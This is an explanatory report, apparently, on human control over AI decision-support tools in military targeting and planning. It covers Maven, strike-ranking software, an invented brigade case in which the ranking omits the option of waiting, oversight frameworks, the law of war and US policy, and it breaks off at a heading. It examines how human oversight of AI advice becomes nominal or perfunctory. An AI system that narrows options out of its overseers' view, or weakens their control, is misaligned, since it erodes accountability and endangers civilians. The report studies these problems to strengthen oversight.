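# Meaningful Human Control over AI Decision-Support Systems in Military Command, and Reflection Machines

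## Decision-support tools in military command

A military decision-support system is software that gives a human decision-maker analyses, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision to that person. Some are old and simple, such as programs that calculate how far an aircraft can fly on its remaining fuel. Newer ones pick out possible targets in drone video, rank the weapons that could hit them and answer an officer's typed questions about the battlefield. It is hard to say how much these newer systems leave for the person to decide, and the answer depends partly on how a headquarters turns information into orders.

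### From information to order

Commanders of large formations leave most of their planning to their staff, the officers who gather information, draft options and advise. Each officer has a field, such as tracking the enemy or counting fuel and ammunition. NATO calls this arrangement command and control. *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025) quotes a definition of the term that covers a commander's authority and responsibilities as well as the work of directing forces and carrying out orders.

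The US Army follows a set procedure called the military decision-making process, and other armies have their own versions. The Lightning Press' *Military Decision-Making Process (MDMP)*, a commercial guide to army doctrine, divides the US process into seven steps. A headquarters receives a mission, and its staff analyses it and then develops several courses of action, each setting out which units go where, when and for what purpose. The staff tests each course, usually by playing it through against the enemy's likely response, and compares the results. The commander picks a course, and the staff writes the order.

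The staff does much of the narrowing of options before the commander chooses, by deciding which facts matter and which courses of action are worth considering. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects the US Army's experience from deployments and exercises, notes in its handbook on the planning process that early errors become "increasingly problematic as planning continues".

Some decisions don't allow time for seven steps. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), distinguishes deliberate targeting, which can take weeks or months, from dynamic targeting, where time is short. Air defence crews may have only seconds. The four-step loop proposed by the US Air Force strategist John Boyd (observe, orient, decide, act) fits all these speeds. Boyd held that the side that completes the loop faster gains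 the advantage, which partly explains why armed forces want decision-support software. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces where AI enters the loop, from filtering sensor data at the first step to steering some weapons at the last. It identifies a particular danger at the second step, where models trained on past data can narrow the interpretation of a situation and reduce the options a commander considers.

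Article 82 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to make legal advisers available to commanders "when necessary" and "at the appropriate level" (quoted in Dinstein, *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict*, 2021). The United States objects to other parts of the protocol but accepts this article. Many states had already begun to employ lawyers for this purpose as the law of war grew more complex, according to the ICRC's *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces*, and the article made the practice a legal duty. In British doctrine, advisers take part in both planning and execution (UK Ministry of Defence, *JDP 3-46*, 2018). The commander makes the decisions, and advisers can assess only the facts and options presented to them.

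### Advice tools and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports a panel on which Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, distinguished these weapons from decision-support systems. An autonomous weapon can connect its data processing directly to the use of force, whereas a decision-support system is part of a longer chain of actions and needs a person to act on its output.

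Decision-support tools differ from autonomous weapons in what the software is connected to. Holland Michel points out that the target-recognition and planning programs that now advise people could do the same job inside an autonomous weapon. Diplomats have nonetheless focused mostly on the weapons. Decision-support tools have had much less scrutiny, although the ICRC says militaries see them as one of the most immediately usable applications of AI.

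### What the tools do

Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, sorts decision-support tools by purpose. Descriptive tools collect and present data, predictive tools estimate what is likely to happen, and prescriptive tools advise on what to do. The ICRC illustrates the range with two outputs. One labels a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. The other gives 85% confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank and recommends a strike with long-range artillery, which leaves the officer far less thinking to do.

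Everything else these tools do depends on fusing sensor data. The best-known system for this is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. It puts drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. The version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed the project, said analysts had previously spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together.

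Other tools nominate targets, meaning they propose what to attack. According to Trabucco and Larsen, Israel's Gospel combines data from drones, satellites and other sensors so that commanders can make targeting decisions quickly.

Collateral damage estimation programs forecast the harm a planned strike would do to civilians. A planner might enter the weapon, the aim point and the surrounding buildings, and get back an expected number of casualties. The legal test is whether the expected harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. In the ICRC's view, a person has to make that judgment, and no technical indicator can replace it.

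Software can also draft and compare courses of action. In an experiment published in 2003 and cited by Holland Michel, a planning tool called ICCES cut one planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. The time saved does not show whether the plans were as good. Maven's recommendation algorithm is narrower in scope. It proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out a given strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel.

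Language-model assistants are the newest kind of decision-support tool. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text that can answer questions in ordinary language. Palantir's Maven Agent Studio supplies such assistants to Maven users. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the US agency that analyses satellite imagery, said that these models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop possible courses of action and find patterns across thousands of detections. In spring 2026 CSIS reported that Anthropic's model Claude had so far powered these functions. By then the Pentagon, after a dispute over permitted uses, had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which requires vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. CSIS did not say which model would replace it.

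Many older decision-support tools follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output and a user can see why. Tools built on machine learning derive their own rules from examples. Holland Michel notes that these tools may return different outputs for similar inputs, and that the reason for a given output may be unclear.

### In service in late 2026

Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, according to a senior Pentagon official quoted in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that all US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region or field, were already using it in March. In October the Marine Corps made it available to all of its commands, according to Terrill's *US Marine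 Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (2026).

NATO has its own version of the Maven Smart System, which its technology agency finished buying in March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). In August 2025, the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) described the software as deployed across Allied Command Operations, the part of NATO that runs its military operations. The system reached initial operating capability in 2026 and is now available to everyone in that command, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. The colonel in charge of the rollout complained of middle-ranking officers who would rather keep using PowerPoint.

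Other systems are at earlier stages. Under a contract with Anduril, the US Army is extending its Next Generation Command and Control system, which runs on the company's Lattice software, to more units, beginning with I Corps (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). During the 2026 war with Iran, technical experts at US Transportation Command sat beside operators and prototyped dozens of apps, some of them AI bots (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

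The total of 100,000 users does not distinguish logistics clerks who consult the map from targeting officers who pick from a ranked list, and only the officers' work raises the questions about force that follow. Staff size is a better sign of change. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which the US 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps used roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour or judgment, but its figures cover only speed, volume and manpower. A large staff is slow and expensive, but it also includes more people who might object.

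### Three options and a missing fourth

In an invented case that uses functions of the kinds described above, an operations officer is on night shift in a brigade headquarters. Her screen marks a rocket launcher beside a row of houses, and an analyst confirms the mark. The software lists three ways to destroy the launcher, ranked by time to strike: artillery in four minutes, an armed drone in nine, and a jet in twenty. The officer dislikes the artillery option because of the houses, so she proposes the drone. The legal adviser reviews the drone strike and its estimated civilian harm and finds the strike lawful, and the commander approves it.

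The brigade's fourth option was to wait. A surveillance drone already overhead could have followed the launcher until it left the village, and the brigade could have struck it on an empty road. The algorithm only ranks assets for a strike, so waiting never appeared on its list, and nobody in the headquarters considered it. The ICRC notes that slowing down, or "tactical patience", is a recognised technique for reducing civilian casualties.

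Human staff also leave out options, and a tired officer working without software might never have thought of waiting. But when an officer drops an option before a briefing, the commander can usually ask what else the staff considered. Here, people who knew nothing about this launcher or these houses decided months earlier that the software would rank strikes by speed, and the screen doesn't show that anyone made that choice.

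### "In the loop" and "on the loop"

By the usual vocabulary, this brigade acted correctly because it had humans "in the loop". The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and Bode sets out how people use it there. A human in the loop has to authorise the release of force against a specific target or one picked from a list. A human on the loop supervises a system that detects targets and fires on them by itself, and may have only a short time to veto an attack. A human is off the loop if the system identifies, tracks and attacks targets without any human involvement or oversight.

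"In the loop" and "on the loop" describe a person's position in a sequence, not what the person adds. An officer who spends an hour checking the imagery against a second source is in the loop, and so is an officer who clicks "approve" because the last forty recommendations looked fine. Decision-support tools by definition leave the decision to a person, so everyone who decides with their help is in the loop, and the label does not distinguish good arrangements from bad ones.

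Bode worries that a human at the end of the process may be "ornamental", and that attention to that human draws attention away from earlier stages such as data preparation. Holland Michel describes how the human can become ornamental when one system merges several analyses that different people used to handle. The user receives a single finished plan and can only approve or reject it, so one judgment, whether to trust the system, replaces a series of military judgments. Klonowska observed on the 2023 panel that time also matters, since a user with one hour to decide will use the same tool very differently from a user with five.

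Meaningful human control is a more demanding standard, which requires that people can understand, shape and refuse what a system contributes, so that others can fairly attribute the outcome to them. It also grew out of the weapons debate. Klonowska doubts that it suits advice tools, because it assumes that the human judges independently, but nobody can cleanly separate the human's influence on a decision from the machine's.

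A reflection machine is one proposal for keeping meaningful human control over a decision-support system. It is a second system, added to the first, that asks the user questions about a planned decision instead of recommending one. Before a drone strike on a launcher, for example, it might ask the officer what would change if the brigade waited for the launcher to move.

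## What human control requires when a machine only advises

A question about waiting might lead the officer to a better plan, or she might click past it. We need a standard to judge whether she was in control, and most existing standards come from debates about weapons.

### From weapons to advice

In 2013 Richard Moyes of Article 36, a London-based campaign group, urged the British government to regulate autonomous weapons and wrote that such efforts should centre on defining "meaningful human control over individual attacks". Wood (2026), who recounts this history in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, notes that Article 36 gave only a passing idea of what the phrase required. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) still treated what makes control meaningful, and how far a person can be from an act in distance or time, as open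 questions. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons now prefers "context-appropriate human judgment and control". Wood suspects that some states found the older phrase too political, but thinks both phrases express the same underlying idea.

Article 36 contrasted meaningful control with perfunctory control, and the contrast matters even more for advice tools, which always leave a person to decide. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that someone who approves every action but lacks the capacity or the conditions to catch the system's failures does not provide the control that law and ethics require. Boardman and McNeish report in *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* that diplomats in the UN group discuss this as "nominal human control", in which an organisation includes people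 mainly to satisfy a policy or to take the blame.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to supply the missing theory of such control. They accept that being in the loop is not enough, and add that a person in the loop may influence one part of a process but not the parts that matter more morally.

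Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on work by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for what they do. Roughly, people control an action if it comes from a decision process that is their own and that responds to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to actions that people carry out through machines, and propose two necessary conditions for control, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Tracing requires that someone can always follow an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who has a proper moral understanding of what the system does.

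Suppose thirty people take shelter overnight in the houses beside the rocket launcher. The commander now has a much stronger reason to avoid artillery, but the brigade's strike-ranking software still lists it first because the time to strike has not changed. The tool alone doesn't track the danger to civilians, but the officer does, and she turns the artillery down. If the condition applies to the officer and the tool together, they pass on the danger to civilians. They still fail on the reason to wait for an empty road, because it never reached anyone who could act on it.

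Tracing runs into a different problem, because the people involved had the necessary understanding between them, but no single person had enough of it for the outcome to be traced to them. The programmers who chose to rank strikes by speed understood the ranking but knew nothing about this village. The officer, who did know the village, was unaware that the list could never include waiting as an option. The commander approved the strike and can be named in a report, but he knew even less than the officer about how the list was produced. What this means for blame is a separate question, covered in the discussion of responsibility gaps.

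Wood objects that the tracking condition is too demanding. A thermostat carries out its owner's wishes without responding to any moral reason. If the owner forgets that a visitor with a medical condition needs a warm room, the owner has failed the visitor, but the thermostat was still under control. International law also does not require weapons to respond to reasons. The objection works well for devices that carry out a decision already made, but less well for advice, because a recommendation becomes part of the reasoning that leads to the decision. An officer who relies on a list that omits a relevant reason may never become aware of it.

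### Six conditions at a command post

Tracking and tracing define what a controlled system must achieve, but not what the people in a headquarters need. A NATO exploratory team worked on that and produced six conditions, which Boardman and Butcher published in 2019. Boardman and McNeish, who work at the British defence ministry's science laboratory, list them again and stress that each is a matter of degree. The examples in the right-hand column below are invented.

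| Condition | What the user needs | What its absence looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Access to all the possible courses of action | The screen offers three strikes and has no field for "keep watching" |
| Ability to affect the system | A way to change its behaviour, now or through limits set earlier | An officer learns that a school has reopened, but only a contractor can add it to the protected sites |
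| Time | Long enough to take in the information, decide and act | Forty proposed targets arrive in an hour, with another forty due in the next |
| Understanding of the situation | An accurate enough picture to make an informed choice | The officer sees a red icon and cannot open the video behind it |
| Understanding of the system | Knowledge of where its information comes from, how good it is and why it recommends what it does | Nobody on shift knows that the "85%" on the screen comes from tests in open desert |
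| Ability to predict | A fair idea of how the system will behave as conditions change | Fog comes in, and the staff cannot tell whether the tool will miss vehicles or mistake tractors for tanks |

A headquarters can meet five of these conditions and still lose control through the sixth. An hour to decide is little help to an officer who can check the tool only against information the tool itself supplied. Someone may also understand in general how image recognition works but be unable to predict what it will do in fog. Boardman and McNeish don't say how much of each condition is enough. That is reasonable for a framework meant to cover everything from logistics to air defence, but each force has to set its own thresholds as a result.

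The six conditions also leave out the user's motives. Sterz and colleagues, in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), define effective oversight by four conditions. Two of them, the power to affect events and access to the relevant knowledge, overlap with the NATO list. The other two are self-control and fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer must intend to reduce risks. An exhausted officer may lack self-control, and a reward system can distort an officer's intentions. Amoroso and colleagues cite an anonymous Israeli source, quoted in *+972 Magazine*, who said that members of a targeting division felt their superiors judged them by how many targets they generated. An officer in that position could have time, information and a working "reject" button but still have a strong reason not to use the button.

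### Who makes the moral decisions

In *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, a paper from the Dutch research institute TNO, van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) set a stricter standard. They consider control meaningful when humans can make all the moral decisions and machines make none. They define a moral decision broadly, as any decision that affects human values, including privacy and safety as well as life. Deciding not to act counts, as does deciding to leave the matter to someone else. Machines may carry out moral decisions that people have already made, as a guided torpedo does when it hits the ship its crew chose. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises a certain kind of engine noise is a harder case, and they concede that there is no sharp boundary.

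This scheme rules out autonomous machine behaviour that influences the outcome of a moral decision, and a ranked list of options plainly does so. Yet it also allows a machine to work jointly with a human on a moral task, and the example given is a decision-support system that analyses courses of action and estimates collateral damage. These two positions are compatible only if the human does a real share of the work. If an officer takes the top item on every list, the ranking determines the decision, regardless of how the tasks are formally divided.

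Van Diggelen and colleagues treat control as spread over many people and over time. They draw on an analysis that divides the path to an attack into 24 stages, beginning with the political decision to go to war, and they place moral decisions all along it. Even a program that sorts radar contacts into friendly and hostile can lead someone further down the chain to use force. People exercise prior control before a moral problem arises, for instance by forbidding a drone to fly low over civilians, and real-time control when the problem is in front of them. Prior control gives people more time to think, but they have better information about the circumstances in real time. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible early and keeping a way to adjust them later.

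In one study, eight soldiers worked with simulated robot dogs in virtual reality on a search-and-rescue mission after an explosion. Some of the soldiers thought control was important but didn't want the heavier workload that came with it, such as having to approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when they couldn't tell what the robot was doing out of sight. A study of eight people working with a robot is weak evidence about planning software, but the complaint about workload would apply to any safeguard that adds approvals.

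*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) likewise points to the hierarchy and the chain of decisions that come before anyone deploys a weapon, and proposes the term "command" instead of "control". The new term suits a headquarters, but it does not help a commander find out what a ranking left out.

### Extended control

Amoroso and colleagues write specifically about advice. They start from the ICRC's 2021 position on autonomous weapons, which would have people able to judge whether a weapon will stay within lawful targets and to step in if it won't. With advice, they argue, the main danger is that the machine distorts what people believe about the situation. Their "extended" meaningful human control therefore requires that decision-makers can do four things:

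- check whether what the system claims to have detected is true
- form a considered and informed judgment about its recommendations
- work out the likely real effects of acting on them
- filter its information and advice.

The standard is demanding, and a force can easily fail to meet it. In nuclear early warning, a missile may arrive in less than 30 minutes, and people may spend the time that a fast detection system saves checking whether the detection is real. In Gaza, according to press reports based on anonymous sources, superiors pressed people to keep up with the machine. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to make sure that the target was male. If that account is accurate, a human approved every strike but had little opportunity to use any of the four abilities.

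One proposal for improving human control has three parts. The first is to design systems around how people think under stress, with interfaces that slow down high-stakes decisions and flag moments when users are likely to rely too heavily on the machine. Reflection machines are an example of this approach. The second is to divide responsibilities clearly among those who design, deploy and operate a system. The third is to train users to question the machine's advice as well as to follow procedures. This training should also address selective adherence, the tendency to accept advice when it matches what one already believes.

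Amoroso and colleagues would prefer a treaty that makes these measures binding but would accept national doctrine and military manuals. They argue for the three routes but report no trials of them. Many forces also buy such software for its speed, and a pause built into the interface gives up some of that speed. If a force adopts only the easier measures, training and organisational changes, its officers will still face the same list at the same pace.

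### Control in advance

The focus on the final decision may be misplaced. Wood argues that people can have meaningful control of a weapon they cannot supervise at all, if they set suitable limits first. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it only at night, when farmers are at home. Choosing the place, time, sensors and target types limits the weapon enough that it carries out the commander's intentions. Wood borrows a distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon follows them, and argues that humans need to be in the policy loop.

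Wood rejects extending the same argument to advice tools on the grounds that a well-limited tool needs less watching. He calls AI decision support an archetypal "will-offloading" system, meaning one to which people hand over their own judgment. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon responsibly has to think through the whole engagement beforehand, whereas someone who receives a recommendation starts thinking after the machine has framed the problem, and may come to trust the machine more than themselves. Wood accepts that good design and training can make an advice tool extend its user's will instead. The order of events matters a good deal in his argument, and a headquarters can change it by having officers write down their own view before they see the machine's recommendations.

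Limits set in advance have another weakness, even for weapons. van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025), in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, argue that prior control works only as far as people can foresee the situation. They imagine a drone with orders to photograph a village along a route that avoids its sacred buildings. If it meets an unexpected funeral procession, the operator may have lost control without doing anything. Designers can make foresight easier by limiting where and for how long a system operates. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon that searches for radars and attacks them by itself, searches for two hours at most and was not designed for cities. A brigade might similarly confine its ranking tool to open country, because the people who write the limits can foresee much less of what will happen beside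 a row of houses.

Michael Santoro, a management professor, goes further in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He argues that people exercise control mainly when they design a system, and that last-minute overrides are least reliable when the stakes are highest. If intelligence has linked a threat to a white van and little else is known, any method of judging vans will sometimes miss an attacker and sometimes mistake an innocent driver for one, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely. Santoro wants the armed forces to set that balance beforehand, through doctrine and rules of engagement, because individuals under stress will each set it differently. Operators would still monitor the system as a whole for signs of failure, but they wouldn't second-guess single decisions.

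Santoro has a good point about consistency. If each shift in a headquarters accepts a different risk to civilians, nobody really controls that risk, however hard the officers think. But his argument concerns an operator with very little time and no more information than the system. Staff who plan a strike over several hours can telephone another unit or ask for a second look at the imagery. Santoro also asks why a human should do better than a model when a situation is too new for the model. One answer is that a commander doesn't have to classify the van and can instead hold fire, follow it or set up a checkpoint, if the tool allows this and there is enough time.

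When control moves into design, it also matters who designs the system. According to *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026), a state can keep a human in the loop while an outside supplier effectively determines the options, the model's behaviour and its limits. The paper therefore argues that states should control, among other things, when a model changes and whether they can go back to an earlier version. Otherwise, a software update could change which strike ranks first on the brigade's list without any officer deciding that it should.

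### What is left for the person at the end

Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, is more pessimistic about humans who are brought in late. Over decades of use, automation has turned air defence crews from active controllers into supervisors, who may have little to do for long periods and then only seconds to decide. Bode finds that such conditions contributed to air defences shooting down civilian airliners or friendly aircraft. In her view, armed forces have come to treat this reduced control as appropriate without ever choosing to. Current practice is therefore a poor guide to what the standard should be.

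Bode writes that when software gives advice, people and software share decision-making and each influences the other. The political theorist Elke Schwarz similarly argued in 2021 that the logic of AI-supported weapons gradually removes the room people need to act as moral agents. Bode's evidence on advice tools is weaker than her evidence on air defence because it comes mostly from public reporting on a few cases in the United States, Ukraine and Israel. She does not conclude that human control is hopeless. She asks states to specify what each person is there to do, whether that is to correct errors, stop the system in an emergency, slow the process down or answer for the result.

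That request helps settle the argument over timing. People who design and configure a tool can set its limits and the balance of its errors better than a tired officer can at night, but they cannot know about the thirty people who moved into the houses yesterday. Someone in the headquarters has to catch what the designers did not foresee, and can do so only if the tool is not the sole source of their information, options and authority.

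### A checklist

The answers to the questions below are specific to one tool, in one headquarters, for one kind of decision. Most will be matters of degree, and an answer that is good for route planning may be poor for a strike.

1. If a fact that matters to the decision changes, such as the number of civilians nearby, does the tool's output change, or does someone reliably notice that it hasn't?
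2. Can the user see, add and choose options that the tool did not list, including waiting?
3. Can the user correct or refuse the output without suffering for it?
4. Is there time to check a recommendation before acting on it?
5. Does the user have information about the situation that does not come from the tool?
6. Can the user explain what the tool ranks by and what it leaves out, and predict roughly where it will go wrong?
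7. Who set the tool's limits, who can change them, and does today's situation still fit them?
8. Which person understands both the tool and the situation well enough to own the outcome, and does that person know it before the decision?

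## What law and policy demand before a commander relies on a tool

Few of the rules that apply to the brigade's strike-ranking software mention software. The law of war binds states and the people who plan attacks. National directives bind a country's own forces, but its government can change them. Summit declarations are not binding. The first of the binding rules applies when a force acquires a tool, long before an officer uses it.

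### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. This duty binds the states that have joined the protocol, which include nearly all NATO members but not the United States. The Pentagon reviews the legality of weapons under its own directives instead.

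The protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method", so it is open to argument whether a tool that only advises needs a review. The narrow reading exempts such tools because ranking software injures nobody, and officers also plan strikes with maps and weather forecasts, which get no legal review. The broader reading treats the brigade's software as part of its method of attack because, unlike a map, the software picks out the strikes an officer will consider. This reading suits the purpose of Article 36 better, since a review is meant to find legal problems before a force comes to depend on a system. It would cover programs that nominate targets or rank strikes, but probably not one that forecasts fuel use. However, a state that prefers the narrow reading breaks no clear rule.

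A tool that gives advice is also harder to review than an artillery shell. Whether it is lawful to rely on a ranked list depends on who receives it, how quickly they must act and what else they can see. A review of the ranking alone would miss an officer who always takes the first item. In the Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), Eric Pouw and Peter Pijpers of the Netherlands Defence Academy add that adaptive systems may behave differently after the review. A useful review would therefore test the tool together with its users and specify which later changes require a new review.

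### Duties before an attack

Those who plan or decide on an attack have their own duties under international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, whatever the reviewers concluded. Additional Protocol I sets out these duties, and most are also customary law, which binds states that have not joined the protocol. The detailed rules apply to attacks, meaning acts of violence against the adversary. Using software to schedule fuel convoys does not trigger them, but forces must take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations.

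The principle of distinction allows attacks only on fighters and military objectives, and Article 57 requires planners to do everything feasible to verify that a target is a fighter or a military objective. Planners also have a duty to assess information from all available sources. In the ICRC's view, someone is unlikely to meet that duty if they rely on a single system's output to decide that an object is a lawful target. The ICRC recommends designs that let users check an output against another source. In the brigade, the analyst who confirmed the mark on the rocket launcher made an independent check only if they looked at something other than the image the software had marked.

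The law sets no required percentage of certainty, but if there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. If a tool reports 85% confidence for each of forty targets and that figure is accurate, a staff that strikes all forty should expect about six to be misidentified.

People are harder to classify than launchers because their legal status can depend on what they are doing at the time. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar, who studies international law at the University of Aberdeen, points out that civilians who join the fighting lose their protection only while they take part. A program that flags people because their data resemble those of known fighters gives the operator a finished profile without that context. Villar concludes that approving such a profile is not the judgment the law requires, whereas a tool that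 only displays information leaves that judgment to its user. The argument is strong for profiles without context, but the line between displaying and recommending is less firm than Villar suggests. An operator with enough time who can open the video and messages behind a profile may recover much of the context, and a map that leaves out some vehicles removes context even though it only displays information.

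Planners must also take all feasible precautions in choosing how to attack, so as to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Timing is one of those choices, so the option missing from the brigade's list is a legal problem. If the brigade could have followed the launcher to an empty road without losing it or letting it fire, a strike beside the houses is hard to defend, even with the drone instead of artillery. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including the military ones, so the strike would be easier to defend if the launcher were about to fire. Article 57 also requires attackers to cancel or suspend a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, so someone has to keep watching after the commander approves the strike.

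Under the proportionality rule, a commander must judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A collateral damage program estimates only the harm, so the commander still has to assess the military advantage of destroying the launcher. If the program's population data are a month old, its estimate will miss the thirty people who moved in last night. A commander who uses the estimate needs to know whom it counts and how old its data are.

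Courts judge these decisions on the information reasonably available at the time, not in hindsight. In its 2003 *Galić* judgment, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected, making reasonable use of the information available. Military lawyers call this the "reasonable commander" standard. A commander who used a well-tested tool under the conditions of its tests, and saw no sign of error, may have made a lawful mistake. That defence is weaker if the commander knew the tool was tested in open desert but relied on it in a village without further checks. Criminal liability has further conditions, covered in the discussion of responsibility.

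The standard can also be a reason to use software. Commanders must consider the information available to them, and a reasonable commander might be expected to use a program that finds civilians the staff would overlook. A greater worry is that the standard may weaken. If most headquarters accept the first recommendation within seconds, doing so may start to look reasonable, much as, in Bode's account, air defence forces came to accept a reduced human role. Written policy can slow this change by stating how much checking a force expects.

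### What Directive 3000.09 covers

The main US policy is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, this requirement does not mean a human must be in the loop. The directive is internal policy that binds the Pentagon and its forces. It excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", so a stand-alone planning tool appears to fall outside it.

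The same function can fall under the directive if it is part of a weapon. The Department of Defense counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it cues potential targets to an operator or prioritises selected ones, as long as the operator still decides which to engage. Such weapons are exempt from the senior review that most autonomous weapons need, in which three top officials must approve the weapon before development and again before fielding. The exemption is based on the assumption that the operator really chooses, but a weapon would still meet the definition if its operator accepted the first item on every list.

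Weapons under the directive must have interfaces that trained operators readily understand, and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. The Pentagon's five ethical principles of 2020 call for AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They apply to any AI system, weapon or not, according to a Pentagon official quoted by Breaking Defense in 2023. Under these principles, staff should understand a tool, but there is no standard for how many of its wrong recommendations they should be able to catch.

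The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and required yearly reviews after that. The memorandum also reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, asking among other things how the new version would guard against friendly fire caused by the targeting recommendations of decision-support systems (Gallego, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, and the 2023 text appears to be the latest public version. The law requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

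CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the directive should cover targeting software as well as the drones and munitions that the software controls. But the paper's proposed definition still depends on whether a system can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it might not cover a tool that requires an officer's click.

A House bill deals with advice directly. Section 1513 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would have the Pentagon write policy for AI that is meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. It names operational planning, target development, the matching of weapons to targets, and engagement recommendations. The policy would have to include:

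- categories of system based on mission, autonomy, human involvement and consequences
- requirements for override, audit and accountability
- testing and training in proportion to the risk
- procedures for fielding a tool quickly after its model, data or setting changes.

In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change." He said the Pentagon had used many AI decision-support systems to plan strikes in the war with Iran.

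Liang (2026) explains in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate committee's version is more specific. It would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and set up a repository of failures and near misses. Such records would let an investigator find out whether the system ever listed waiting as an option. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. Both are still bills, so neither is binding yet.

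### Limits set by the supplier

A company can also use contracts to restrict what its software does. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the supply-chain-risk label followed. The dispute had little to do with advisory uses, such as the use of Claude in Maven. Villar observes that drawing the line at fully autonomous weapons suggests that the main safeguard is a human who authorises the strike.

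The courts have split over the Pentagon's response. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Both rulings concern the government's treatment of a supplier and do not address how far a commander may rely on a model's advice.

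NSPM-11 further weakens vendors' ability to set limits. Vendors may not unilaterally withdraw a deployed model from military use, even over safety concerns, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*. The memorandum also orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use of their products, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) explains. Limits on advisory uses will therefore have to come mainly from the law of war and the Pentagon's own rules.

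### Britain, NATO and the European Union

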